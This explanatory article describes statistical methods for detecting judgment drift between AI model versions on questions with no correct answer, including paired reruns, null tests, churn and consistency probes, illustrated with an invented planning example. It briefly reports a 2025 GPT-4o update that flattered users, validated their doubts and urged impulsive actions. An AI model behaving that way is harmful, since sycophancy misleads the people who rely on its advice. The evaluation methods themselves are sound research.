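# Detecting judgment drift between AI model versions when there is no correct answer

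## What it means for a model's judgment to change when no answer is correct

Judgment drift is a change, from one version of an AI model to the next, in the positions the model takes on questions that have no accepted correct answer. The models here are large language models, which people consult about whether a policy is wise, how to read a contract clause, or how serious a risk is. Developers replace these models often. Anthropic, for example, released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. A test with an answer key will show whether a new version is better at arithmetic, but there is no key for how strict it should be about risk. Someone who asks the same question in March and in October may get opposite advice without knowing that the model has changed.

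In a test of scientific peer review, Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave two versions of Claude Opus the same instructions and the same 183 randomly drawn conference submissions. Opus 4.6, from February, rated 62% of the papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5, from September, rated only 10% there. Ninety-five papers moved from the accept side to the reject side, and none moved the other way. We can't tell from these results which version judged the papers better. Comparing them with human ratings would help little, because human reviewers often disagree. Across 36,464 submissions to the same conference, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

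### How developers update and serve models

A developer first trains a base model on a large body of text, then adjusts its behaviour in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. The base model learns to imitate examples of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the model's final behaviour.

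A model's advice can change without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Results from OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

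Users still knew the model as GPT-4o, a name that had already covered several major updates. Software that uses a model through an API, the interface a provider offers to other programs, also requests it by name. That name can be a snapshot name, which refers to one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produces), or an alias, which the provider can redirect to new weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with each release and gives two weeks' notice by email.

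A date in a model's name used to be a fair sign of a fixed snapshot, but a name without a date can now refer to one too. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-opus-4-6" is a fixed snapshot, while the older "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic warns that changes to the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling code around a snapshot can slightly alter its answers. Settings can have a larger effect. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's coding tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three causes, none of which affected the API: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions)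 that limited the length of answers.

For this reason, "version" here means one fixed state of a model together with its system prompt, its temperature (which controls how random its answers are) and whether it reasons before answering. The reasoning setting can hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers to other questions hardly moved with reasoning switched on but shifted steadily with it switched off. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, instead treat the whole deployed system as the unit, including document search, memory and human review. That unit suits questions about what advice a customer receives, but attributing a change to the model requires keeping the rest of the system fixed.

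Outsiders have limited means of checking what they are served under a given model name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released and found that 11 gave a different distribution of outputs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. One paper does report a change in a dated OpenAI snapshot. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran an identical protocol on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May and June 2026, got opposite results, and attributed the difference to a silent update. This is a single case with eight runs a month, and a change in the serving software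 might also explain it.

Snapshots also expire. OpenAI will shut down gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on 14 January 2027, and after that most comparisons with it will have to rely on answers saved beforehand.

### Three ways of lacking an answer key

An accuracy benchmark is a set of questions with accepted answers, known as ground truth, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Most questions in policy analysis, legal interpretation and risk assessment can't be scored this way, though the reasons differ. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses three tasks in which correctness is hard to check, each for a different reason: evaluating chess positions, forecasting events and making legal judgments.

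**In some cases, the answer exists but nobody knows it.** A chess position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, even when no one can work out which. Much of risk assessment is like this. For example, the soil under an old factory is either contaminated or not, whatever the consultant concludes.

**The answer will be known later.** A forecast can eventually be checked, but often too late to help, because the provider may have replaced the version by then. Following advice can also make it impossible to check. If a council takes advice to refuse a building because of traffic, nobody can count the cars it would have brought. The later result may also be only a proxy for what the model was judging. Guo will score the AI reviewers against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026, but those decisions are themselves human judgments about the papers.

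**Some questions have no correct answer**, such as how much flood risk is worth accepting for forty new homes. Whether legal interpretation belongs in this category is disputed. A court can rule on an ambiguous clause, but some legal philosophers hold that even hard cases have one right answer, which the court may find or miss. If they are right, hard legal questions belong with the chess positions, though there is still no answer key to score a model against.

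Most real requests for advice mix these cases. For example, a memo on a new road contains traffic forecasts that someone can check in five years, but also a trade-off between journey times and woodland that has no correct answer to check against.

### A definition

Let *x* be a question in fixed wording, and let *y* be a verdict: the position an answer takes, coded into a small set of categories such as approve, refuse or decline to say. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, a version does not have one verdict on *x*. It has a probability for each, written P(*y*|*x*). Judgment drift on *x* is a difference between P_old(*y*|*x*) and P_new(*y*|*x*). One common measure of its size is the total variation distance:

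D(*x*) = ½ Σ_y |P_new(*y*|*x*) − P_old(*y*|*x*)|

The distance is 0 when the two versions give every verdict equally often and 1 when they have no verdict in common.

From here on we use an invented example in which a planning officer asks for a memo on whether to permit the conversion of a disused riverside warehouse into forty flats. Suppose the old version recommends approval in 70% of runs, recommends refusal in 25%, and declines to recommend either in 5%, while the new version's figures are 40%, 50% and 10%. Then D = ½(0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30, so 30 percentage points of probability have moved from approval to the other two outcomes.

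Gao and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues test a stricter condition, that two models produce the same distribution of whole texts for every prompt. Judgment drift breaks that condition, but so does a change in style, such as using more bullet points. The method of Chauvin and colleagues can detect a single step of extra training from the model's response to the letter "x". This makes it excellent for detecting that a model has changed, but it doesn't show whether the judgment in the warehouse memo case has changed.

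The net change in the approval rate can also hide changes in individual verdicts. If ten applications go from approve to refuse and ten others go from refuse to approve, the rate stays the same. Churn, the share of questions whose verdict changed in either direction, counts all twenty. In Guo's comparison of 183 papers, every changed verdict moved downward, so churn and net change were both 52%.

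### Changes that are easy to mistake for drift

Sampling noise is the variation in one version's answers to the same question. In the warehouse example, two runs of the old version give different verdicts 44.5% of the time, which is 1 − (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²). One run of the old version and one of the new differ 59% of the time. But two runs of the new version differ 58% of the time, so an officer who compares single memos has almost no chance of recognising a 30-point drift.

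Lowering the temperature does not remove all the noise. Chauvin and colleagues note that a model's internal probabilities fluctuate with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, do not accept a custom temperature.

A model is sensitive to wording if its judgment changes when the question is rephrased, even though the version stays the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses "drift" for cases where rephrasing a problem, without changing its correct answer, flips a model from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Wording also affects decisions on open questions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas and found that models' decisions remained unstable even after it excluded rewrites that had altered a material fact. Deciding whether a rewrite is still the same question also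 takes judgment. One AI auditor in that study flagged a changed fact in 3.3% of the rewrites, and another in 11.7%. If an officer retypes the warehouse question from memory in October, both the wording and the model version may have changed.

A long conversation also changes the question, because the model's input includes everything said so far. If the officer objects three times and the fourth answer recommends approval, the position has changed within a conversation even though the model version is the same.

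A model's verdicts can also shift because the mix of questions has changed. A council's records might show fewer recommendations to approve simply because developers have begun to submit worse schemes. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of one sample of papers and 28% of another. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 68 points on one set of papers and 14 on another, so the size of the drift depends on the questions as well as the two versions.

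### What can change in a piece of advice

Two memos on the warehouse can differ in at least six respects.

| What changes | Old version's memo | New version's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Factual estimate | The site has a 1% chance of flooding each year | The chance is 3% |
| Reasoning | Subtracts the warehouse's former lorry traffic from the traffic the flats will bring | Omits the subtraction |
| Weights on considerations | The need for housing outweighs the loss of a historic frontage | The frontage outweighs the housing, on the same facts |
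| Threshold for acting | Approve if the yearly chance of flooding is below 5% | Approve if it is below 2% |
| Willingness to answer | Makes a recommendation | Lists the arguments and leaves the choice to the committee |
| Style | "Approval is reasonable, with conditions" | "Do not approve without these conditions" |

The verdict alone doesn't show whether a model's estimate or its threshold changed. A refusal on grounds of flooding might come from a higher estimate of the risk, a lower threshold for refusal, or both. Guo could partly separate the two because the models also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Opus 4.6 gave an accepting rating to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had a higher threshold, between the 52nd and the 58th. Two Gemini models from Google had nearly the same threshold, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but their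 estimates differed. The earlier model placed the median paper at the 75th percentile, and the later one placed it between the 56th and 57th. Estimates also fell somewhat in the Opus line, where Opus 5.5 placed the papers lower.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the model graded. Some made it stricter and others more lenient, even within one model family.

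It is harder to observe how much weight a model gives each consideration. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward mentioned a paper's novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. The later versions may care more about novelty, or they may be better at noticing when it is missing, and counting mentions can't distinguish between these explanations.

A model's willingness to answer is simpler to measure. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4 was less willing to answer opinion surveys in June 2023 than in March.

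Style can affect the measured verdict if whoever codes the memos mistakes a stern tone for a refusal. Guo had a third model rate the critiques that the two Opus versions wrote. The later version's critiques lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 points, and by 24 points after a rewrite removed the evaluative language. Tone probably accounted for some of the difference and content for most of it.

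A change in judgment is an improvement if the new model uses better facts, reasons better or makes fewer mistakes, but still weighs the considerations the same way. It is a value shift if the model weighs the same considerations differently or uses a different threshold for acting. After an update, both kinds of change can appear in a single memo.

### The evidence available

Putting the warehouse question to both versions many times can show whether their verdicts differ by more than one version's verdicts vary between reruns. Consistency probes test whether either version is coherent, which repeating one question cannot establish. They are sets of related questions whose answers should stand in a known relation, whatever the right answer is. For instance, adding a free flood wall to the plans should not make approval less likely. Fluri and colleagues found an AI judge that granted a defendant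 bail only after they had added a felony to the criminal record.

AI graders, which are language models that classify other models' answers, can identify what changed across thousands of memos, too many for people to read, provided the grader itself has not changed. Panels of planners or lawyers can judge whether the new advice is more defensible, and their judgments show how much competent people disagree about that. Researchers can also deliberately train a model to drift by a known amount, then test how small a change a given method would detect. Audits of released versions measure how much drift the public has encountered. To learn whether the new refusal comes from a better reading of the flood map or from less tolerance for floods, an investigator has to specify the facts in advance and check whether the two versions still give different advice.

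## Asking both versions the same questions many times

A paired rerun asks the old and new versions the same set of questions, repeating each question several times, and compares their answers question by question. It requires a way to code each answer but no answer key. Suppose the planning office in the warehouse example has 100 past applications on file and wants to know whether the new version would advise differently on them.

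### Setting up the comparison

The investigator first fixes the wording of every question and all the settings, including any text that software adds to the prompt automatically. Many open models come with a template that writes the current date into the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six such models on four benchmarks and changed only this date. When they switched from one random date between 2024 and 2026 to another, a median of 6.6% of the items changed between right and wrong, although the average score moved by only about 2 points. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of the items. None of the eleven evaluation programs they checked fixes the date by default.

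An office that compares memos the old version wrote in March with memos the new version writes in October could mistake an effect of the date in the prompt for drift. Alternating between the two versions on the same day avoids this. Saving the full prompt with each answer lets other people check the comparison. Providers of commercial models may add a date on their own servers, where users can neither set nor see it, but both versions should at least get the same date if they run on the same day.

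*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to make each version's answers more consistent, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variation between questions. At temperature zero, a version generally gives its most likely verdict every time. A fall in the approval rate from 55% to 45% then looks like a complete reversal, while a fall from 95% to 55% doesn't show up at all.

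Like GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude 5 Sonnet don't allow this. They ignore any custom temperature, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so a script that sets it to zero may run at the default without any warning.

The number of runs depends on what the office wants to learn. If it only cares about the warehouse, it needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 70% to 40%. If it wants to measure the average change across the whole file, two runs per application may be enough.

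Someone then codes each memo as approve, refuse or decline to say, ideally without knowing which version wrote it. An AI grader can do this for thousands of memos, but its errors become part of the measurement. The resulting table has one row per memo, listing the application, version, run and verdict. Free software can do much of the remaining arithmetic. For example, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that turns a per-item table into confidence intervals and significance tests.

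### Rerunning one version as a null test

Before comparing the two versions, the investigator compares two independent runs of the same version as if they came from different versions. The net difference should be zero, apart from chance. This holds even if the person or program coding the memos is biased, since the same bias affects both runs.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports this test on 220 prompts. An AI judge rated two sets of answers from one unmodified model on a seven-point scale. The second set scored 0.05 points lower on average (95% confidence interval −0.18 to +0.08), so the test found no statistically significant difference. Kaplan added a third set of answers, produced by a faster technique that in theory leaves the probabilities of the model's outputs unchanged. During development, this extra control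 exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

Unlike net change, churn does not average out to zero, because two runs of one version will usually disagree on some questions and every disagreement counts. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Churn between versions therefore means little until the investigator knows the churn within each version. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) attributes a substantial share of the apparent change between two Mistral graders to sampling noise.

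The null test should cover both versions, because the new one's answers may vary more than the old one's. It should also span the same conditions as the main comparison, because two runs made a minute apart can't show how much the answers vary from one day to another.

### The average change and its standard error

For application *i*, let p_old,i be the share of the old version's runs that recommend approval, and p_new,i the share for the new version. With *n* applications, the average change and its standard error are:

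d_i = p_new,i − p_old,i

d̄ = (1/n) Σ d_i

SE = √[ Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The standard error measures how much d̄ would typically vary if the office drew a different set of similar applications and ran everything again. A 95% confidence interval runs from d̄ − 1.96 SE to d̄ + 1.96 SE.

Now suppose that, with one run each, the old version approves 60 of the 100 applications and the new version approves 62. The pairs look like this:

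| | New version approves | New version does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Old version approves | 44 | 16 |
| Old version does not approve | 18 | 22 |

Eighteen applications have d_i = +1, sixteen have −1, and the other 66 have 0. The average change is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 5.9, so the 95% interval runs from about −9.5 to +13.5.

If the office had compared the two approval rates without matching the applications, the standard error would have been 6.9. Pairing helps because some applications are easy for any version to approve, and subtracting one version's verdict from the other's removes that shared effect. Miller calls the gain "free" because it requires no extra answers. The gain is larger when the two versions agree more closely on which applications deserve approval.

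Many investigators also word each question in several ways, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. If the office writes six versions of each application and runs each ten times, it gets 6,000 memos from each model version, but it still has only 100 independent cases. If all 60 memos on a case always agreed, treating them as independent would make the standard error nearly eight times too small. Answers to real questions are less uniform, but the standard error can still be much too small. On a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

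One remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws 100 applications at random from the file, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It keeps all of an application's paraphrases and runs with it. The program then computes the average change, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Kaplan used 10,000 draws in the drift study, where each question had six paraphrases. If five of the applications concern the same riverside site, they should stay together as well.

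An error common to every question remains no matter how many questions are asked. If every request begins with the same instruction, a quirk in how the new version responds to that instruction affects every answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much the scores AI models give to texts vary with the choice of grader and the phrasing of its prompt. In applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small. More data made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that was still off. The office can guard against this by repeating the comparison with a few differently worded instructions.

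### Churn can be large when the net change is small

A change in the average is a poor measure of churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate and a successor that is 91% accurate, which may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. The range is much wider when approval rates are near the middle of the scale. Two versions that approve 60 and 62 of the same 100 applications could disagree on anywhere from 2 to 78 of them.

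In the planning example they disagree on 34. The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that changed. With *b* changes toward approval and *c* away from it, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 16)² / (18 + 16) = 4/34 ≈ 0.12

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level, so 0.12 gives no sign of a change. To reach significance, the 34 changes would have had to split at least 23 to 11. McNemar's test is working correctly here, since it tests only whether one direction of change is more common than the other. But an applicant who was approved before and is now refused gains nothing from someone else's new approval.

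The null test provides a baseline by comparing two runs of the same version. Suppose two runs of the old version disagree on 6 applications out of 100, and two runs of the new version also disagree on 6. If the versions had the same judgment, they would disagree with each other on about 6 as well. Instead they disagree on 34, an excess of 28 percentage points. The standard error of that excess, computed case by case, is at most 5.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

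Excess churn also has an exact connection with the definition of judgment drift. For a single question *x*:

P(old and new differ) − ½ [P(two old runs differ) + P(two new runs differ)] = ½ Σ_y [P_new(y|x) − P_old(y|x)]²

The right-hand side is zero only when the two versions give each verdict at the same rate. For the warehouse, the excess is 59 − ½(44.5 + 58) = 7.75 points. This is smaller than the total variation distance of 0.30 because the excess squares each difference. The advantage of the excess is that its estimate averages zero when nothing has changed. The estimated total variation distance averages more than zero; for example, it averages 0.18 with ten runs from each of two identical versions that approve half the time.

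Abbas and colleagues propose measuring churn as a routine check after each update of a deployed system, with outcomes such as answering, abstaining and escalating to a person. Their formula assigns each version a single outcome per request. If the outcome varies between runs of the same request, the measured churn will include sampling noise unless the operator subtracts it.

### How small a change the test can detect

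Before spending money on a rerun, the office can work out whether the test could detect the change it cares about. The minimum detectable drift, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection, is:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. With a standard error of 5.9 points, the 100 applications can reliably reveal only a net change of about 16 points or more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift to about 8 points would take four times as many applications, or 400. According to Kaplan, an office that wants a 90% chance of detection must multiply the minimum detectable drift by 1.16. Kaplan's own test could detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points on its main set of 30 questions.

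Extra runs help less than extra questions. Miller splits the standard error into its sources. With *K* runs of each version per question:

SE = √[ (ω² + σ²_old/K + σ²_new/K) / n ]

Here σ²_old and σ²_new are the average variances between reruns of each version, and ω² is the variance of the true change from question to question. Extra runs reduce only the σ² terms. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6. If the budget covers a fixed number of memos, using as many applications as possible gives the most precise estimate of net change, but the null test still needs at least two runs on some applications.

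How much averaging helps depends on whether results vary more between runs or between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both for many pairs of models and found that variation between runs was usually larger once the comparison was paired. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant with a single unpaired run. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

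Repeated runs would help the planning office much less. Its versions are each steady from run to run but differ from each other on many applications, so most of the variance comes from the drift. Ten runs instead of one would reduce the standard error only from 5.9 points to about 5.4. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

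If the office cares only about these 100 applications, not similar future ones, the ω² term drops out. The standard error from sampling noise alone is about 2.4 points. The net change of 2 points is still within the noise, but the office could now detect a change of 7 points.

The same table of verdicts provides the null test's measure of noise, which is better calculated question by question than from the totals of whole runs. When Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate, because it reduced all the data to five numbers.

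### When the test finds nothing

A result that isn't significant does not show that two versions agree. The test may simply have been too small. To support a claim of no change, the investigator needs an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval:

equivalence bound = |d̄| + 1.645 × SE

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method makes two separate tests, one for a change above the upper limit and one for a change below the lower limit, each at the 5% level. In the planning example the bound is 2 + 9.6, or about 12 points, so the office can say that any net change is probably smaller than that in either direction. It hasn't ruled out a 5-point change, which it might consider important. To bring the bound down to 5 points, it would need about 370 applications, even if the measured change were exactly zero.

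The investigator should choose the acceptable margin before seeing the data, based on the consequences of a difference that large. In the work on inference optimizations, Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale before the run, as the smallest difference of practical interest. A pooled interval of ±0.11 points required 220 prompts, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would have required about 1,100.

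A bound on net change does not limit churn. The office's two versions could pass an equivalence test on the approval rate with a 12-point margin even though a third of the verdicts have changed. To claim that the advice is stable, the office would also have to put an upper limit on the excess churn.

### The Reliable Change Index and two real updates

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found large shifts in both directions despite small overall gains in accuracy. The study compared two pairs of small open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 80,000 answers in all. The questions were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 47.7% for Qwen.

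To decide which individual questions had changed, Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it serves to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. A test question takes the place of the patient:

RCI_i = (p_new,i − p_old,i) / S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here, p is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and SD is the spread of those shares across all the questions. The reliability *r* measures how consistently a model performs when asked again. Cacioli estimated it by repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two halves and correlating the halves. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. This required a shift of at least 0.167 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen. Because the shares can only change in steps of 0.1, both thresholds require a change of at least two answers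 in ten.

By this measure, accuracy changed reliably on 21% of the questions between the Llama versions and on 28% between the Qwen versions. For Qwen, accuracy rose on 306 questions and fell on 254, so the changes largely cancelled out and overall accuracy rose only modestly. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and Qwen 3 did worse in law, but each improved in the other three subjects.

More than half the questions in each pair showed no measurable change because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the remaining 652 Qwen questions, 86% changed. The Llama figures are less certain because Cacioli gives two incompatible counts of changed questions, 426 and 591. The larger count would mean that 30% of all the Llama questions changed, instead of 21%.

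Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single-shot test, in which each version answers once at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change in this comparison, the single-shot test missed 179, or 42%. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those, or 25%, showed no reliable change. The 25% is a share of the flagged questions, though Cacioli describes it as a share of the unchanged ones. False alarms come to about 5% of the unchanged questions, so asking only once is more likely to miss a reliable change than to flag an unchanged question.

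The index probably overstates the number of real changes, though. It applies one threshold to every question, based on the average noise across the whole set, including the questions with no noise. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of ten answers from an identical model will differ by two or more correct answers about 50% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, this happens 24% of the time. Cacioli considers the single threshold conservative, because even more change appeared with separate thresholds for each level of difficulty, but notes that a statistical model built for this kind of data would handle the uneven noise better.

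The largest shifts are hard to explain as noise. On a given question, identical versions would differ by four or more answers in ten at most 12% of the time. Among the questions that Cacioli classed as changed, 84% of Qwen's shifted by at least four answers in ten. The median shift was nine in ten for Qwen and five in ten for Llama.

Cacioli checked the counts against chance by randomly shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. The 306 Qwen improvements narrowly exceeded 299, the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, but the 254 deteriorations did not. Cacioli concludes that random shuffling could have produced that many deteriorations.

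This result is weaker evidence against real change than it appears. Tossing a coin to label each of the 560 changed Qwen questions an improvement or a deterioration would give almost exactly the same threshold of 299. Such a permutation preserves the size of every change and randomises only its direction, so it tests net change, as McNemar's test does. The deteriorations fell short of the threshold because they made up fewer than half of the changes, but they could all be real.

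The Llama result has the opposite problem. Improvements (321) and deteriorations (270) both exceeded the cut-off of 229, but they add up to a fixed total, so they can't both exceed what a fair coin would usually give. The cut-off fits a total of 426 changed questions, while 321 and 270 add up to 591. This mismatch probably explains why both counts exceeded the cut-off.

One way to test the amount of change would be to pool the twenty answers to each question and split them at random into two groups of ten. Repeating the split many times shows how many questions would pass the threshold if the versions were identical.

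### Replacing accuracy with the rate of a verdict

The arithmetic in these methods requires only that each answer be coded as 1 or 0. If 1 means "recommends approval" instead of "correct", p_old,i becomes an approval rate, and the paired difference, the null test, the equivalence bound and the Reliable Change Index all work as before. *FutureBench* (2026) used McNemar's test in a similar way, to compare how often models adopted a false answer under different prompts.

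Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study "negative flips", questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Without an answer key, flips can be counted in much the same way, but they can't be labeled negative or positive. The office can report that 18 applications moved toward approval and 16 away from it, but it can't treat either number as a count of improvements. A blind side-by-side test, in which people pick the memo they prefer without knowing its source, addresses the separate question of quality.

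Accuracy also puts all wrong answers into one category, so it misses a change from one wrong answer to another. On two of their benchmarks, Zahran and colleagues found that a median of 1.4 times as many items changed answer as changed between right and wrong. Advice has no default grouping like this, so with three verdicts the office should either test each one separately or use excess churn, which covers all three at once. If it tests many verdicts, or looks for changes in each of 100 applications, it must also correct for the number of tests. At the 5% level, 100 tests would produce about five false alarms even if both versions judged every application the same way.

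Noise may be worse for advice than for exam questions. Cacioli's reliability figures were higher because there were many questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. An office that picks difficult, finely balanced applications will have fewer cases where the model always gives the same answer, so it should measure the noise in its own file rather than copy the number of runs from a benchmark.

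The choice of applications can also make drift appear to go in one direction. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, the new version did worse on 105 of the questions that the old version had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and better on none. Scores that start near the top of the scale have little room to rise. If the planning office tested only applications that the old version had approved, it would find movement toward refusal even if the new version were no stricter overall. The file should therefore include past refusals, chosen without regard to either version's output on them.

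Finally, the comparison can detect only changes that move an answer from one category to another. Abbas and colleagues point out that their churn measure cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same. If the old version approves the warehouse conversion outright and the new one approves it on condition that the developer builds a flood wall, both memos count as approvals unless the office has a separate category for conditional approval.

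## Consistency probes, which test each version against itself

A paired rerun can show that a third of the verdicts have changed, but not whether either version's verdicts are consistent with each other. If a version approves the warehouse conversion, then refuses it once the developer adds a free flood wall, the planning office can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether the conversion should be approved.

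Consistency probes look for conflicts of this kind. Fluri and colleagues, who proposed the method, express each probe as a rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f(x) is the model's answer to question x. P is a relation between the questions, such as "the second application is the first plus a flood wall", that a person can verify. Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy, whatever they are. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which. Programmers have used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, since the 1990s to check software whose correct output they don't know.

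Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists. There is none for how much flood risk to accept for forty homes, so neither verdict on the warehouse is wrong in their sense. But the two verdicts are inconsistent: if flooding is bad, no way of weighing it against housing supports approval without the wall and refusal with it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives this argument a formal basis in representation theorems from economics. Under such a theorem, a set of choices obeys certain rules if and only if some coherent set of beliefs or preferences could have produced it. No coherent beliefs or preferences can therefore justify answers that break the rules. Andrews stresses that the beliefs and preferences behind answers that obey the rules could still be terrible.

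### The main types of probe

| Probe | First question | Related question | Required relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Should the council permit the conversion? | Should the council allow the conversion? | Same verdict |
| Format | Write a memo with a recommendation | Answer in one word | Same verdict |
| Order of options | Approve or refuse? | Refuse or approve? | Same verdict |
| Negation | Is approval justified, yes or no? | Is approval unjustified, yes or no? | Opposite answers |
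| Monotonicity | The site has a 1% chance of flooding each year | The chance is 3%, all else equal | Risk rating no lower |
| Irrelevant attribute | The applicant is called Harris | The applicant is called Patel | Same verdict |
| Transitivity | Is the warehouse a better site than the mill, and the mill better than the garage? | Is the warehouse better than the garage? | Yes, if both earlier answers were yes |
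| Probability | How likely is a flood within ten years? | How likely is one within twenty? | At least as likely |

Some of these relations are safer to assume than others. Swapping the order of two options doesn't change the substance of a question, but a paraphrase can accidentally change a relevant fact. Negation works only when the two options are exact opposites, and "approve" and "refuse" aren't if the council can also defer its decision.

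Monotonicity probes suit risk assessment because people can often agree on which of two cases is worse without agreeing on how bad either is. To test bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made ten altered versions of each, all clearly better or worse than the original. For 78 of the suspects (5%), GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

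Which attributes count as irrelevant can depend on values. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant. Sympathy had influenced professional judges in the same experiment but did not influence GPT-4o. *Judge AI* (2026), a later study with the same main title, repeated the test on more models and found that the effect varied between them. Anyone who thinks mercy belongs in such decisions won't count a response to sympathy as a violation. Posner suggests in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that models' perfect consistency in applying legal rules may itself be a weakness.

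Other details are clearly irrelevant. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of various share returns on the next trading day. Its answers contradicted one another significantly more when they added that the user had drunk coffee that morning. The contradictions increased most when they added that the user was optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was 70%.

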